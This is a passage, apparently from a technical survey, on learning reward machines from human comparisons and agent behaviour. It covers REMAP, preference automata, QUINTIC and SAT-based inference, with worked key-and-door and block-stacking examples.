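3. It extends the table until it is closed and consistent, returning to step 1 for each new word.
4. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, assigns each remaining variable an output from a known finite list, in the right order.
5. The learner proposes the resulting machine. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample and its true output. The learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, and returns to step 1.

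Without the merging in step 2, every word would have a different variable, so no two rows would match and the table would never close.

### A run on the key-and-door machine

REMAP learns Moore machines, so it has to find the three-state form of the key-and-door machine. The output of a word is the reward for its last event, so kd has output 1 and kdk has output 0. Suppose the learner knows that every output is 0 or 1.

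The table starts with a row for the empty word ε in its upper part, rows for k and d in its lower part, and one column for the empty suffix. The teacher says all three words have equal value, so they share one variable, x. The table is closed and consistent, so it gives a one-state machine. Nothing restricts x yet, so suppose the solver sets x = 0. The teacher rejects the machine and returns the counterexample kd with output 1.

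The learner moves k and kd to the upper part and adds kk, kdk and kdd below. The teacher ranks kd above all the other words, so kd gets its own variable, y, which equals 1. Now ε and k have the same row but d and kd have different rows, so the table is inconsistent. The learner adds the suffix d and asks about the new words dd, kkd, kdkd and kddd.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by d |
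|---|---|---|
| ε | x | x |
| k | x | y |
| kd | y | x |
| d | x | x |
| kk | x | y |
| kdk | x | y |
| kdd | x | x |

The first three rows are all different, and each of the last four matches one of them. The table is now closed and consistent, with states ε, k and kd. Since x < y and y = 1, the solver must choose x = 0. The teacher confirms the machine.

To get a reward machine, we move each state's output onto the arrows that lead to it. The states ε and kd then have the same rewards and the same successors, so they merge, giving the two-state machine. The run used eleven words and two equivalence queries.

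### What determines the output values

A teacher who only ranks words, like any judge who answers without noise, reveals the order of the outputs and nothing more about their sizes. In the run above, the learner could determine the values because it was also given the list of possible outputs and the counterexample's true output.

Suppose the list were 0, 1 and 5. Knowing only that x is less than y, the solver could choose 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or 1 and 5 for x and y. If the person gives 5 for opening the door, the solver would learn from the counterexample kd that y = 5, but x could still be 0 or 1. If the solver then chose x = 1 and the correct value were 0, the teacher would reject the machine again, perhaps returning ε with output 0.

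The three possible machines have the same states and transitions and differ only in their outputs. So once the table contains the right words, comparisons alone determine the structure of the memory. If the number of different outputs among the words equals the length of the list, the order also determines every value.

### What REMAP guarantees

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always proposes a smallest machine that fits the answers so far. A counterexample therefore means the machine has too few states or the solver chose a wrong output. Each failed proposal leads to more states or one more known output, so the process must end. If the true Moore machine has n states and there are q possible outputs, REMAP needs at most n + q − 1 equivalence queries. For the key-and-door machine, the limit is 4.

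If m is the length of the longest counterexample and there are p kinds of event, the table never contains more than

$$\bigl(n+m(n+q-1)\bigr)(1+p)\,n$$

different words. This limit is 99 for the key-and-door run, which used 11. REMAP sorts the words with a standard sorting method, so the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of words.

Much of this efficiency comes from the equivalence queries. Suppose a lock gives reward 1 for one secret sequence of 20 keys and doors, and 0 for every other word. All other words tie, and a tie only rules out the two words compared, while there are about a million sequences of that length. An equivalence query returns the secret sequence immediately.

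But a person can't answer an equivalence query exactly without having their own preferences written out as a machine. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also consider a teacher who checks the proposed machine on a random sample of words. For the k-th proposal, the teacher draws at least

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d}+k\ln 2\right)$$

words. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine then gives the wrong output on at most a fraction ε of words drawn in the same way (here d is a probability, not the door). If both numbers are 0.05, the four possible checks in the key-and-door example take 74, 88, 102 and 116 words. To carry out these checks, the person must know the correct output for every sampled word, which is closer to scoring than to comparing.

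The guarantee also allows the learner to miss the lock altogether. In the experiments below, the sampled words average five events in length. The secret sequence would come up about once in 360 million draws, so a one-state machine that always outputs 0 would almost certainly pass.

### Experiments in OfficeWorld and CraftWorld

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds. Four were in OfficeWorld, where an agent might deliver coffee and mail or patrol several rooms. Ten were in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft, where the agent has to collect materials and build objects in the right order. The teacher that compared trajectories was a program with access to the true machine, not a person.

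With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always learned the correct machine. With sampled queries, REMAP ran 100 times on each task, and each learned machine was tested on about 35,000 words for the smaller tasks and 24.6 million for the largest. As the teacher checked more words per proposal, the share of learned machines that made no mistakes approached 100% on all 14 tasks. The gap in reward between agents trained on the learned machines and agents trained on the true machine also shrank to zero.

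In the runs with exact queries, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.2114 × N ln N, where N is the number of words in the table. For 1,000 words this gives about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would query 1,000 outputs. Sorting 1,000 words without ties would take at least 8,500 comparisons. REMAP needs far fewer because the words have only a few different outputs, so most words tie with many others.

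### Two assumptions about the teacher

REMAP's teacher ranks words by their final output, so it can give different answers from a judge who adds up rewards. The summing judge is indifferent between kd and kdk, which both return 1, but REMAP's teacher prefers kd because its last event opens the door. The summing judge prefers kdkd to kd, while REMAP's teacher considers them equal. The two judges agree if only the last event of a trajectory can earn a reward, as when each episode ends when the task is completed.

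REMAP would fail if a judge who sums rewards answered its questions. The words ε, kd and kdkd would need three different outputs, so the solver could not find a solution with only the outputs 0 and 1. With a longer list of outputs, REMAP would never finish, because it would keep adding states to record the running total.

The other assumption is that the teacher never makes a mistake. If 1% of answers were wrong, fewer than one run in a million would get through 1,460 comparisons without an error. A single wrong answer of "equal" permanently merges two variables. Hsiung and colleagues list inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference as future work.

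### A fixed set of comparisons

Often a learner has only a record of past judgments, so it can't choose which words people compare. Rahmani and Fu study this case and also allow people to say that two words are incomparable.

In the example, a robot bee pollinates a garden with tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another type of flower. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips falls in between, as does pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids, and the supervisor can't compare these two outcomes.

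Rahmani and Fu represent such preferences with a preference automaton. Each memory state has a rank, and a word has the rank of the state it leads to, so this again ranks words by final state. The ranks are only partially ordered, so two words with different ranks are incomparable if neither rank is above the other. A single number per word cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

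It is NP-complete to decide whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons. The proof starts from the problem of finding a small automaton that accepts one list of words and rejects another, which Gold showed to be hard in *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978). To turn this into a preference problem, suppose a person is indifferent among the accepted words, indifferent among the rejected words, and prefers every accepted word to every rejected one. One problem then has a solution with k states exactly when the other does. Ten accepted and ten rejected words give 300 comparisons, so the translation doesn't make the problem much larger.

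This is consistent with REMAP's efficiency because REMAP can query any word that would settle whether two prefixes lead to the same state, while a learner with a fixed record may have to guess.

### Merging states

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is efficient because it merges states greedily instead of searching for the smallest automaton. It first groups words that people called equal, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, and gives each group a rank. It orders the ranks by people's strict preferences, including those implied by chains. It then builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the recorded words. States for words that people compared have a rank, and the rest are blank.

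The algorithm goes through the states from the shortest prefix to the longest and tries to merge each one with an earlier state. If the merged state has two successors for the same event, those successors must merge too, and this can continue down the tree. If two states with different ranks would have to merge, the algorithm undoes the attempt and tries the next earlier state.

In one of their examples, the memory tracks whether the number of a's in a word is even or odd, and likewise for b's. The person prefers words in which both numbers are even, or both are odd, to words in which only one is odd, but can't compare both-even words with both-odd words. The tree has 15 states.

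The algorithm first tries to merge a with ε. This would turn the event a into a loop, so a and aa would end in the same state. The person prefers aa to a, so the algorithm rejects the merge. Later it tries merging aa with ε, which forces aab to merge with b and aabb with bb. None of these merges combines states with different ranks, so the algorithm accepts them. The four states ε, a, b and ab remain after all the merges.

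### Which samples are good enough

The algorithm is certain to find the smallest automaton if the record is what Rahmani and Fu call a characteristic sample. The definition takes the shortest word that leads to each state of the true automaton and requires that:

- each of these words, followed by any one event, is a prefix of some word in the record,
- whenever such an extension leads to a different state from one of the shortest words, some continuation gives the two words different ranks, and the comparisons reveal this,
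- every state is the final state of some word in the record,
- the comparisons, including chains of them, reveal every tie and every strict preference among the words in the record.

The first condition covers all the transitions, and the second prevents wrong merges. The fourth matters because the algorithm treats two ranks as incomparable if no chain of preferences links them, so it could mistake a missing comparison for a person's inability to choose.

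For a characteristic sample, the running time is at most proportional to m³p² + c³, where m is the total length of the words, p is the number of kinds of event and c is the number of comparisons. However, checking whether a sample is characteristic requires the true automaton, so a learner with only the record can't do it.

Rahmani and Fu could check because they generated the data for the bee robot themselves. They drew random words averaging three flowers in length and compared each with a third or a half of the others. The table shows how many samples out of ten were characteristic and how many the algorithm learned the correct automaton from.

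| Words | Characteristic (a third compared) | Correct | Characteristic (half compared) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm sometimes succeeded on samples that were not characteristic, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the experiment with a third of the comparisons, only the fourth condition ever failed for samples of 300 or more words. When it did, the words were varied enough, but the comparisons did not determine how all of them ranked.

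Comparing each of 200 words with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons, all of which have to be correct. Computing time was short, at less than a minute for the largest samples.

### Judges who add up rewards

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) drops the assumption that only the final output counts. Its algorithm, QUINTIC, still uses comparisons and equivalence queries, but the teacher can rank words by the sum, the discounted sum or the product of the outputs produced while reading each word. The learner has to know which of these rules the teacher uses.

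Sums make it harder to fill in the table, because the learner can't always tell whether two outputs are equal. Suppose it is checking whether opening a door for the second time gives as much reward as the first. The teacher prefers kd to k, so the first opening gives a positive reward, and prefers kdkd to kdk, so the second does too. The teacher also prefers kdkd to kd. These answers would all be the same if the second opening gave a reward of only 0.5.

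QUINTIC therefore guesses which undecided outputs are equal. It prioritizes guesses with as many equalities as possible, since these tend to give fewer states, and tests the resulting machines with equivalence queries. If none of them is correct, it goes back and guesses again. It tries short chains of guesses before longer ones, and the proof that it finds a smallest machine relies on this order.

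In the experiments, QUINTIC learned all 25 target machines under each of the four rules (the three above and ranking by final output), although some tables left more than 1,000 equalities undecided. QUINTIC also found the right machines when the teacher said only that the predicted total for the counterexample was wrong, without giving the true total, but the solver tended to take longer.

QUINTIC identifies the smallest machine and its output values, but it needs equivalence queries to do so, because doubling every reward would leave all the comparisons unchanged. It also needs a teacher that ranks total rewards without noise.

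### Related learners

Several other methods combine preferences with automata but identify something different. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) use a mixture of yes-or-no labels and comparisons to learn an automaton that accepts or rejects words. They assume that people never prefer a rejected word to an accepted one. Any word that people prefer to an accepted word must therefore be accepted too, so a comparison can sometimes replace a label.

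*PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili et al., ICML 2026) uses a version of L* to learn a policy for playing a game from a source of preferences and a set of safety rules. It searches possible moves for deviations that the source prefers to the current policy, and corrects the source when the policy breaks a safety rule. It does not learn the reward, and many reward machines can lead to the same policy.

*RLAF* (2025) works in the opposite direction. It uses an automaton with known memory states to generate preferences between trajectories, then learns a reward from those preferences. The learned reward is useful for training an agent.

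### Noisy answers over summed rewards

None of these learners has a guarantee for the setting in which a person adds up rewards and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, and no published algorithm seems to have one. The closest work, Smith and Wang's *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, builds a weighted automaton from a limited number of real human comparisons and uses it to track an agent's progress through a task. In a case study in Minigrid, a simple grid world, agents with the automaton learned tasks with ordered steps that they failed to learn without it. This shows that the automaton was useful, but not that it was the person's smallest machine.

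Repeating each question can reduce the noise. Suppose REMAP learns from a judge who ranks words by final output, with Bradley–Terry noise, and that different outputs are at least 1 apart. REMAP then has to distinguish a tie from a preference of at least 73%. About 410 judgments of each pair, or 600,000 in total, are enough to get all 1,460 comparisons in a 1,000-word table right with 95% probability. Repetition alone would not help with a judge who sums rewards, because REMAP would still need infinitely many states.

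It is better to use the noise. The log-odds of preferring the word we to the word w give the reward for the event e after the history w. The learner can write this number in Angluin's table in place of an output, with the single events k and d as the first suffixes. The key-and-door machine then gives these rows:

| Prefix | Reward for k | Reward for d |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 |
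| kk | 0 | 1 |
| kd | 0 | 0 |

With ε and k in the upper part, the table is closed and consistent, and its two states form the smallest machine. The algorithm doesn't need a list of possible outputs or a teacher who supplies true values. The entry for a longer suffix would be the sum of the rewards along it.

The learner still needs a substitute for the equivalence query. If it knows that the person's machine has at most two states, then by the 2n − 1 bound it only needs to check words of up to three events. This takes 14 pairs, including the ten in the table. If the rewards are whole numbers, the learner can round each estimate to the nearest whole number. With 200 judgments of each pair, or 2,800 altogether, the chance that every entry is then right is about 99%.

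This small example leaves out some difficulties. Smaller rewards would take many more judgments to detect. People would also have to compare a trajectory with a longer version of itself, and the environment would have to allow an episode to end at either point. With a limit of ten states, the full check covers about a million words, so the learner would have to sample them and could miss a rare sequence such as the one that opens the lock.

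## When do different machines lead to the same behaviour?

The learners in the last section look for a machine with the right returns, or at least the right ranking of words. If the machine is needed only to train an agent, a weaker match is enough, because machines with different returns can lead to the same optimal behaviour. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal behaviour looks the same to an observer who cannot see the memory state.

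Return-equivalent machines are always policy-equivalent, but the converse is false. Return-equivalent machines give the same reward at every step of every word, so any policy earns the same return under both, whatever the discount rate. An agent trained on the machine with the split "key held" state keeps track of three states instead of two, but it still walks to the door from both B1 and B2.

### Shifting reward between steps

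We have already moved the reward for opening the door to the moment of picking up the key, by giving each memory state a potential φ(u). For an agent that multiplies rewards by a discount rate γ for each step of delay, the change becomes

$$\rho'(u,e)=\rho(u,e)+\gamma\,\varphi(\delta(u,e))-\varphi(u).$$

Let γ = 0.9, φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 1. Time now matters, so the table needs a column for steps on which nothing happens.

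| Memory state | Event k | Event d | Uneventful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no key; start) | pays 0.9, moves to B | pays 0, stays in A | pays 0, stays in A |
| B (key held) | pays −0.1, stays in B | pays 0, moves to A | pays −0.1, stays in B |

This machine pays nothing for opening the door, yet it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the original. Suppose an agent in memory state u follows some plan for T steps. The potentials in between cancel, and the discounted total changes by

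$$\gamma^{T}\varphi(u_T)-\varphi(u).$$

If the episode never ends, the first term goes to zero. The second term is the same for every available plan, so the best plan does not change. For example, under both machines, picking up the key and going straight to the door is worth 0.9, and wasting one step on the way lowers this to 0.81.

A person who compares trajectories by adding up rewards would give different answers under the two machines. They would prefer kd to dk under the original machine but have no preference under the shifted machine, where both words return 0.9.

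The shift is guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged only if the agent uses the same discount rate as the formula and φ is 0 in every memory state where an episode can end. Suppose the agent has one step left and can reach either a key or a coin worth 0.5, but not the door. It takes the coin under the original machine but the key under the shifted one, because the shift adds 0.9 for the key and the episode ends before any of that is subtracted.

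Noise in the rewards can also change people's judgments without changing optimal behaviour. In the stochastic reward machines of Corazza and colleagues, the transitions follow fixed rules, but each reward is drawn at random from a distribution. They prove that two of these machines induce the same optimal policy in an environment if they have the same expected reward at every step of every event sequence. A door that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability therefore leads to the same optimal policy as a door that always gives 1. But if the judge sees the reward that was drawn, they have a 69% chance of preferring a trajectory with the random door to one with zero reward, compared with 73% for a trajectory with the fixed door.

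### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Shehab and colleagues study what an observer can learn from a record of how an agent acts, instead of from people's comparisons. The observer knows how the environment works and which event each of its states produces, but sees neither the rewards nor the memory states.

The agent in their setting maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which is λ times the entropy of its choice at each step. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With this bonus the optimal policy is unique, and it gives every action some probability. Its log-odds have a familiar form:

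$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(b\mid s,u)}=\frac{Q(s,u,a)-Q(s,u,b)}{\lambda}.$$

Here Q(s, u, a) is the total, including bonuses, that the agent expects if it takes action a in environment state s and memory state u and then acts optimally. The agent's choices are like Bradley–Terry judgments between two futures that follow the same history. In the comparisons in earlier sections, a person can compare two trajectories that differ from the first event, but an agent can only choose what to do next from where it is. A reward shift lowers Q for every action by the same φ(u), which cancels in the formula, so behaviour cannot reveal it. Even with the states and transitions known, this leaves one free number per memory state.

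The observer can't see u, so Shehab and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour by event history instead. For each attainable word w and each environment state s that the agent can be in after w, they record the distribution over actions,

$$\pi(a\mid s,w)=\pi\bigl(a\mid s,\delta(u_0,w)\bigr),$$

where δ(u₀, w) is the memory state that w leads to from the start. They call this table the prefix tree policy, and define two machines as policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same table. For machines with one state, this is the usual notion of equivalence in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour.

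If the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. For example, an agent standing between the key and the door heads for the door after k and for the key after d, so k and d lead to different states. But identical behaviour doesn't show that two histories led to the same state, because an agent can have the same preferences among its next moves in two different memory states. Unlike behaviour, returns can show that two histories are equivalent as well as that they differ.

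### Searching for the fewest states

Shehab and colleagues turn these pairs of histories into a machine using a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of logical conditions. For each pair of memory states and each event, one variable records whether the event leads from the first state to the second, so four states and four events require 64 variables. The conditions are that each event leads from each state to exactly one state, and that the two histories in each pair end in different states. The search begins with one state and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Shehab and colleagues then use inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

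An optional condition is that repeating an event straight away never changes the memory. This holds for the key-and-door machine, and for any task where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place. It fails for the door that needs two keys, where a second k moves the memory from "one key" to "two keys". When the condition holds, the solver can ignore immediate repetitions, which leaves fewer pairs to encode. In the patrol task, this cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7 seconds to under 1.

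The solver receives only histories up to some length, so it might accept a machine that fails on longer ones. A bound of |S|u² events, for |S| environment states and at most u memory states, rules this out by the loop-cutting argument used earlier for the patrol task. Suppose the learned machine sends two long histories to the same memory state, although the agent acts differently after them in some environment state. Cutting the loops out of both gives two attainable histories within the bound that end in the same states as the originals, in both the true machine and the learned one. The agent therefore still acts differently after the two short histories, and the learned machine still sends them to the same memory state. This is a contradiction, because the solver had already received these histories and should have assigned them different memory states.

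For the block-stacking task below, with 60 environment states and at most three memory states, the bound is 540 events. In practice the observer can often stop much sooner. The true machine always satisfies the conditions, so the search can end once the solver has listed every solution and they are all renamings of one another.

### Six solutions, two solutions and more than a thousand

On the patrol task's 16-cell grid, histories of up to six events left the solver with six four-state machines. These are the 3! versions of the true machine that result from renaming its states while keeping the start state fixed.

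In the second kind of task, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. The blocks can form 60 configurations, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for building three particular ones, a, b and c, in order. Every other configuration produces the event I, for "intermediate". With histories of up to nine events, the solver found two machines, which were again the same as the true machine except for the names of their states.

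In the last task, the robot has to build a and then b, after which it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through configuration d, it immediately gets 0.2 and then nothing, whatever it does. The true machine has four memory states, which we can call "start", "a built", "success" and "trapped". Shehab and colleagues' solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit histories of up to eight events, but only one three-state machine, up to renaming of the states.

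The robot's behaviour doesn't reveal the trap because its actions after success or the trap don't affect its reward. Every step gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so the entropy bonus makes the robot choose actions uniformly at random in both. No pair of histories requires the two states to be separate, so the three-state machine needs only "start", "a built" and one end state.

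A reward shift shows how the smaller machine can have suitable rewards. Suppose the reward of 1 begins with the step that completes b. Give "success" a potential of 10 and the other states 0. With γ = 0.9, each step in "success" then pays

$$1+0.9\times10-10=0,$$

and the event b that leads there pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. "Success" and "trapped" now pay 0 for everything and are never left, so they merge. The three-state machine pays 10 once for completing the task and 0.2 once for falling into the trap. No merging of the kind that preserves returns could have produced it, because the two states had different rewards before the shift.

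The thousand larger machines arise because the fourth state is redundant. Suppose it is a second copy of the end state. The repetition condition then allows each event to leave both copies fixed, send both to the first copy, or send both to the second. The four events a, b, d and I therefore give 3⁴ = 81 tables, before we count the choices of which copy the robot enters first or the ways of naming the states. One of the machines on the list is the true one, but we cannot tell which from the robot's behaviour.

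The published version of this work, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to an observer who has only demonstrations from an optimal policy, without the exact probabilities. It adds experiments with a robotic arm with continuous positions and with real data from mice. As with estimated rewards, chance differences in estimated probabilities can split one memory state into several.

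### Would a comparison reveal the trap?

Suppose a person judges the robot by the undiscounted sum of these rewards and follows the Bradley–Terry model. The word aIb has a return of 1 and aIdb has a return of 0.2, so the person prefers aIb 69% of the time. This one comparison rules out the shifted machine, which gives a reward of 10 for b and predicts a preference of over 99.9%.

It does not reveal a separate trap state, however. A three-state machine that pays 1 for b, 0.2 for d and nothing afterwards predicts 69% too. To expose the hidden state, people have to see what happens next. We can extend both words by one uneventful step:

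| Comparison | Return difference, true machine | Preference | Preference with one end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| aIb against aIdb | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| aIbI against aIdbI | 1.8 | 86% | 69% |

If both words ended in the same memory state, the extra step would add the same amount to each return and the percentage could not change. The rise from 69% to 86% therefore means that success and the trap lead to different memory states. With about 50 judgments of each pair, the two percentages are two standard errors apart. One pair alone cannot show this, because a machine in which both words end in the same state can match any single return difference by adjusting the reward for b.

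This also works if people only compare trajectories of equal length. The returns of aIbI and aIdb differ by 1.8, and those of aIbII and aIdbI by 2.8. If aIbI and aIdb ended in the same state, adding I to both would leave the difference unchanged.

Comparisons of every word, including ε, determine all the returns and therefore the optimal behaviour in any environment, so unlimited comparisons are at least as informative as behaviour. Limited comparisons may miss something that behaviour reveals. For example, the person described earlier, who gives 1 for picking up a key and takes it back when the agent uses the key, seems to have no preferences if all the trajectories end without a key. But an agent trained on these rewards with a discount rate of 0.9 picks up the key as soon as it can, then puts off opening the door for as long as it can, because a later penalty counts for less. Observing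 this change in behaviour is enough to establish two memory states.

The two kinds of evidence also require different assumptions. To infer rewards from behaviour, the observer has to know the environment's dynamics, the discount rate and λ, and has to assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward. Comparisons require none of this, and a person can judge a robot's trip through a warehouse without being able to steer the robot. But comparisons require a model of how people judge, such as the assumption that they add up rewards, which isn't needed when inferring rewards from behaviour.

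### Learning the events as well

So far the observer has known which event each environment state produces. Shehab and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2026 paper. The observer sees only the cells the robot passes through and how it acts after each sequence of cells, and has to work out both the machine and which cells produce the same event.

The method stays much the same, except that the solver now also has variables for the event that each cell produces. If the robot acts differently in the same cell after two sequences, those sequences must have led to different memory states. The bound |S|u² still holds. The names of the events are now arbitrary too, like those of the states. On the patrol task with sequences of up to nine cells, the solver found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to name the memory states and the six ways to name the events. It sorted all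 16 cells into the correct rooms, and did so again when the rooms had irregular shapes like Tetris pieces. In a second task, the robot had to repeatedly carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. All 12 solutions were correct up to renaming.

At length nine, the patrol task produces about 414 million pairs of sequences that must differ. These pairs take up nearly 25 gigabytes, and their number grows exponentially with length. Because of this volume, the researchers gave the solver only a random sample of the pairs for the exhaustive version.

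They instead have the learner ask about a few well-chosen sequences. The learner solves the problem for short sequences, which leaves many candidate machines, and samples some of them. It then looks for pairs of sequences that are one step longer and end in the same cell, where about half of the sampled candidates put both sequences in the same memory state and the rest put them in different states. For the 250 pairs that split the sample most evenly, it checks how the expert behaves after each sequence. If the expert acts differently after the two sequences, every candidate that puts them in the same state is wrong, so a single pair can eliminate about half the candidates. If the expert acts the same way, the learner can eliminate nothing, because the expert may act the same way in different memory states. The learner then repeats the process with sequences one step longer.

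| Patrol task | All sequences | Chosen sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs that must differ | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The learner started with 1,152 candidates at length six. When it sampled 200 of them each time, only the 36 correct solutions remained by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. With samples of 100, this happened in 25 trials. A learner that asked about random pairs still had 378 candidates on average. In the pickup task, the learner started with 10,000 candidates and, by choosing its pairs, reached the correct solutions by length 12 in all 15 trials. Random pairs had not usefully narrowed the candidates by length 20.

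The researchers stop the search when all remaining candidates are renamings of one another. They note that this rule may be stricter than necessary, because policy-equivalent candidates could be good enough. On the trap task with four states allowed, the search would never end under this rule, since the spare state can always take more than one form. It would end with a test for policy equivalence, but they leave adding one to future work.

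### Which standard for which use

To predict a person's further judgments, the learner needs the right differences in return between trajectories. Policy equivalence does not guarantee these differences. The shifted key-and-door machine is policy-equivalent to the original, but it wrongly predicts a tie between kd and dk.

Policy equivalence is enough for training an agent in the environment that produced the data, as long as the discount rate and the rules for ending an episode stay the same. It may be the better target, since it can allow a smaller machine, which gives the agent fewer states to track.

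A reader who wants to check a machine against what the person values needs the return-minimal one, because a machine that only preserves behaviour can misrepresent those values. The shifted key-and-door table seems to describe someone who rewards collecting keys, dislikes carrying them and is indifferent to doors. From the three-state machine for the trap task, a reader would conclude that success and failure are followed by the same thing. The smaller machine is still suitable for predicting what the agent will do. In the trap task, it summarises the robot's behaviour well because the robot has exactly three ways of acting.

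Transfer to a new environment is the most demanding use. Policy equivalence is defined relative to one environment and can depend on that environment's accidental features. If the key lies in the only doorway, an agent always has it when it reaches the door, so a memoryless reward of 1 for the door leads to the same behaviour as the true machine. In a building with the key in another room, an agent with the memoryless reward would walk straight to the door and get no reward from the true machine. Comparisons from the first building would not expose this mistake, because dk never occurs there. The learner therefore needs to know the returns of the words that the new environment can produce.

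Even a pure reward shift can fail to transfer to an agent that discounts future reward more heavily. Suppose a robot that has already built a is one step from the trap and five steps from completing b. With a discount rate of 0.9, b is worth about 6.6 and the trap 0.2 under both the true machine and the three-state machine, so the robot heads for b. With a discount rate of 0.5, the endless reward after b is worth only 0.125 under the true machine, so a robot trained on it goes to the trap. The three-state machine still gives a reward of 10 for b, which is worth 0.625 from five steps away, so a robot trained on it would go on to build b.
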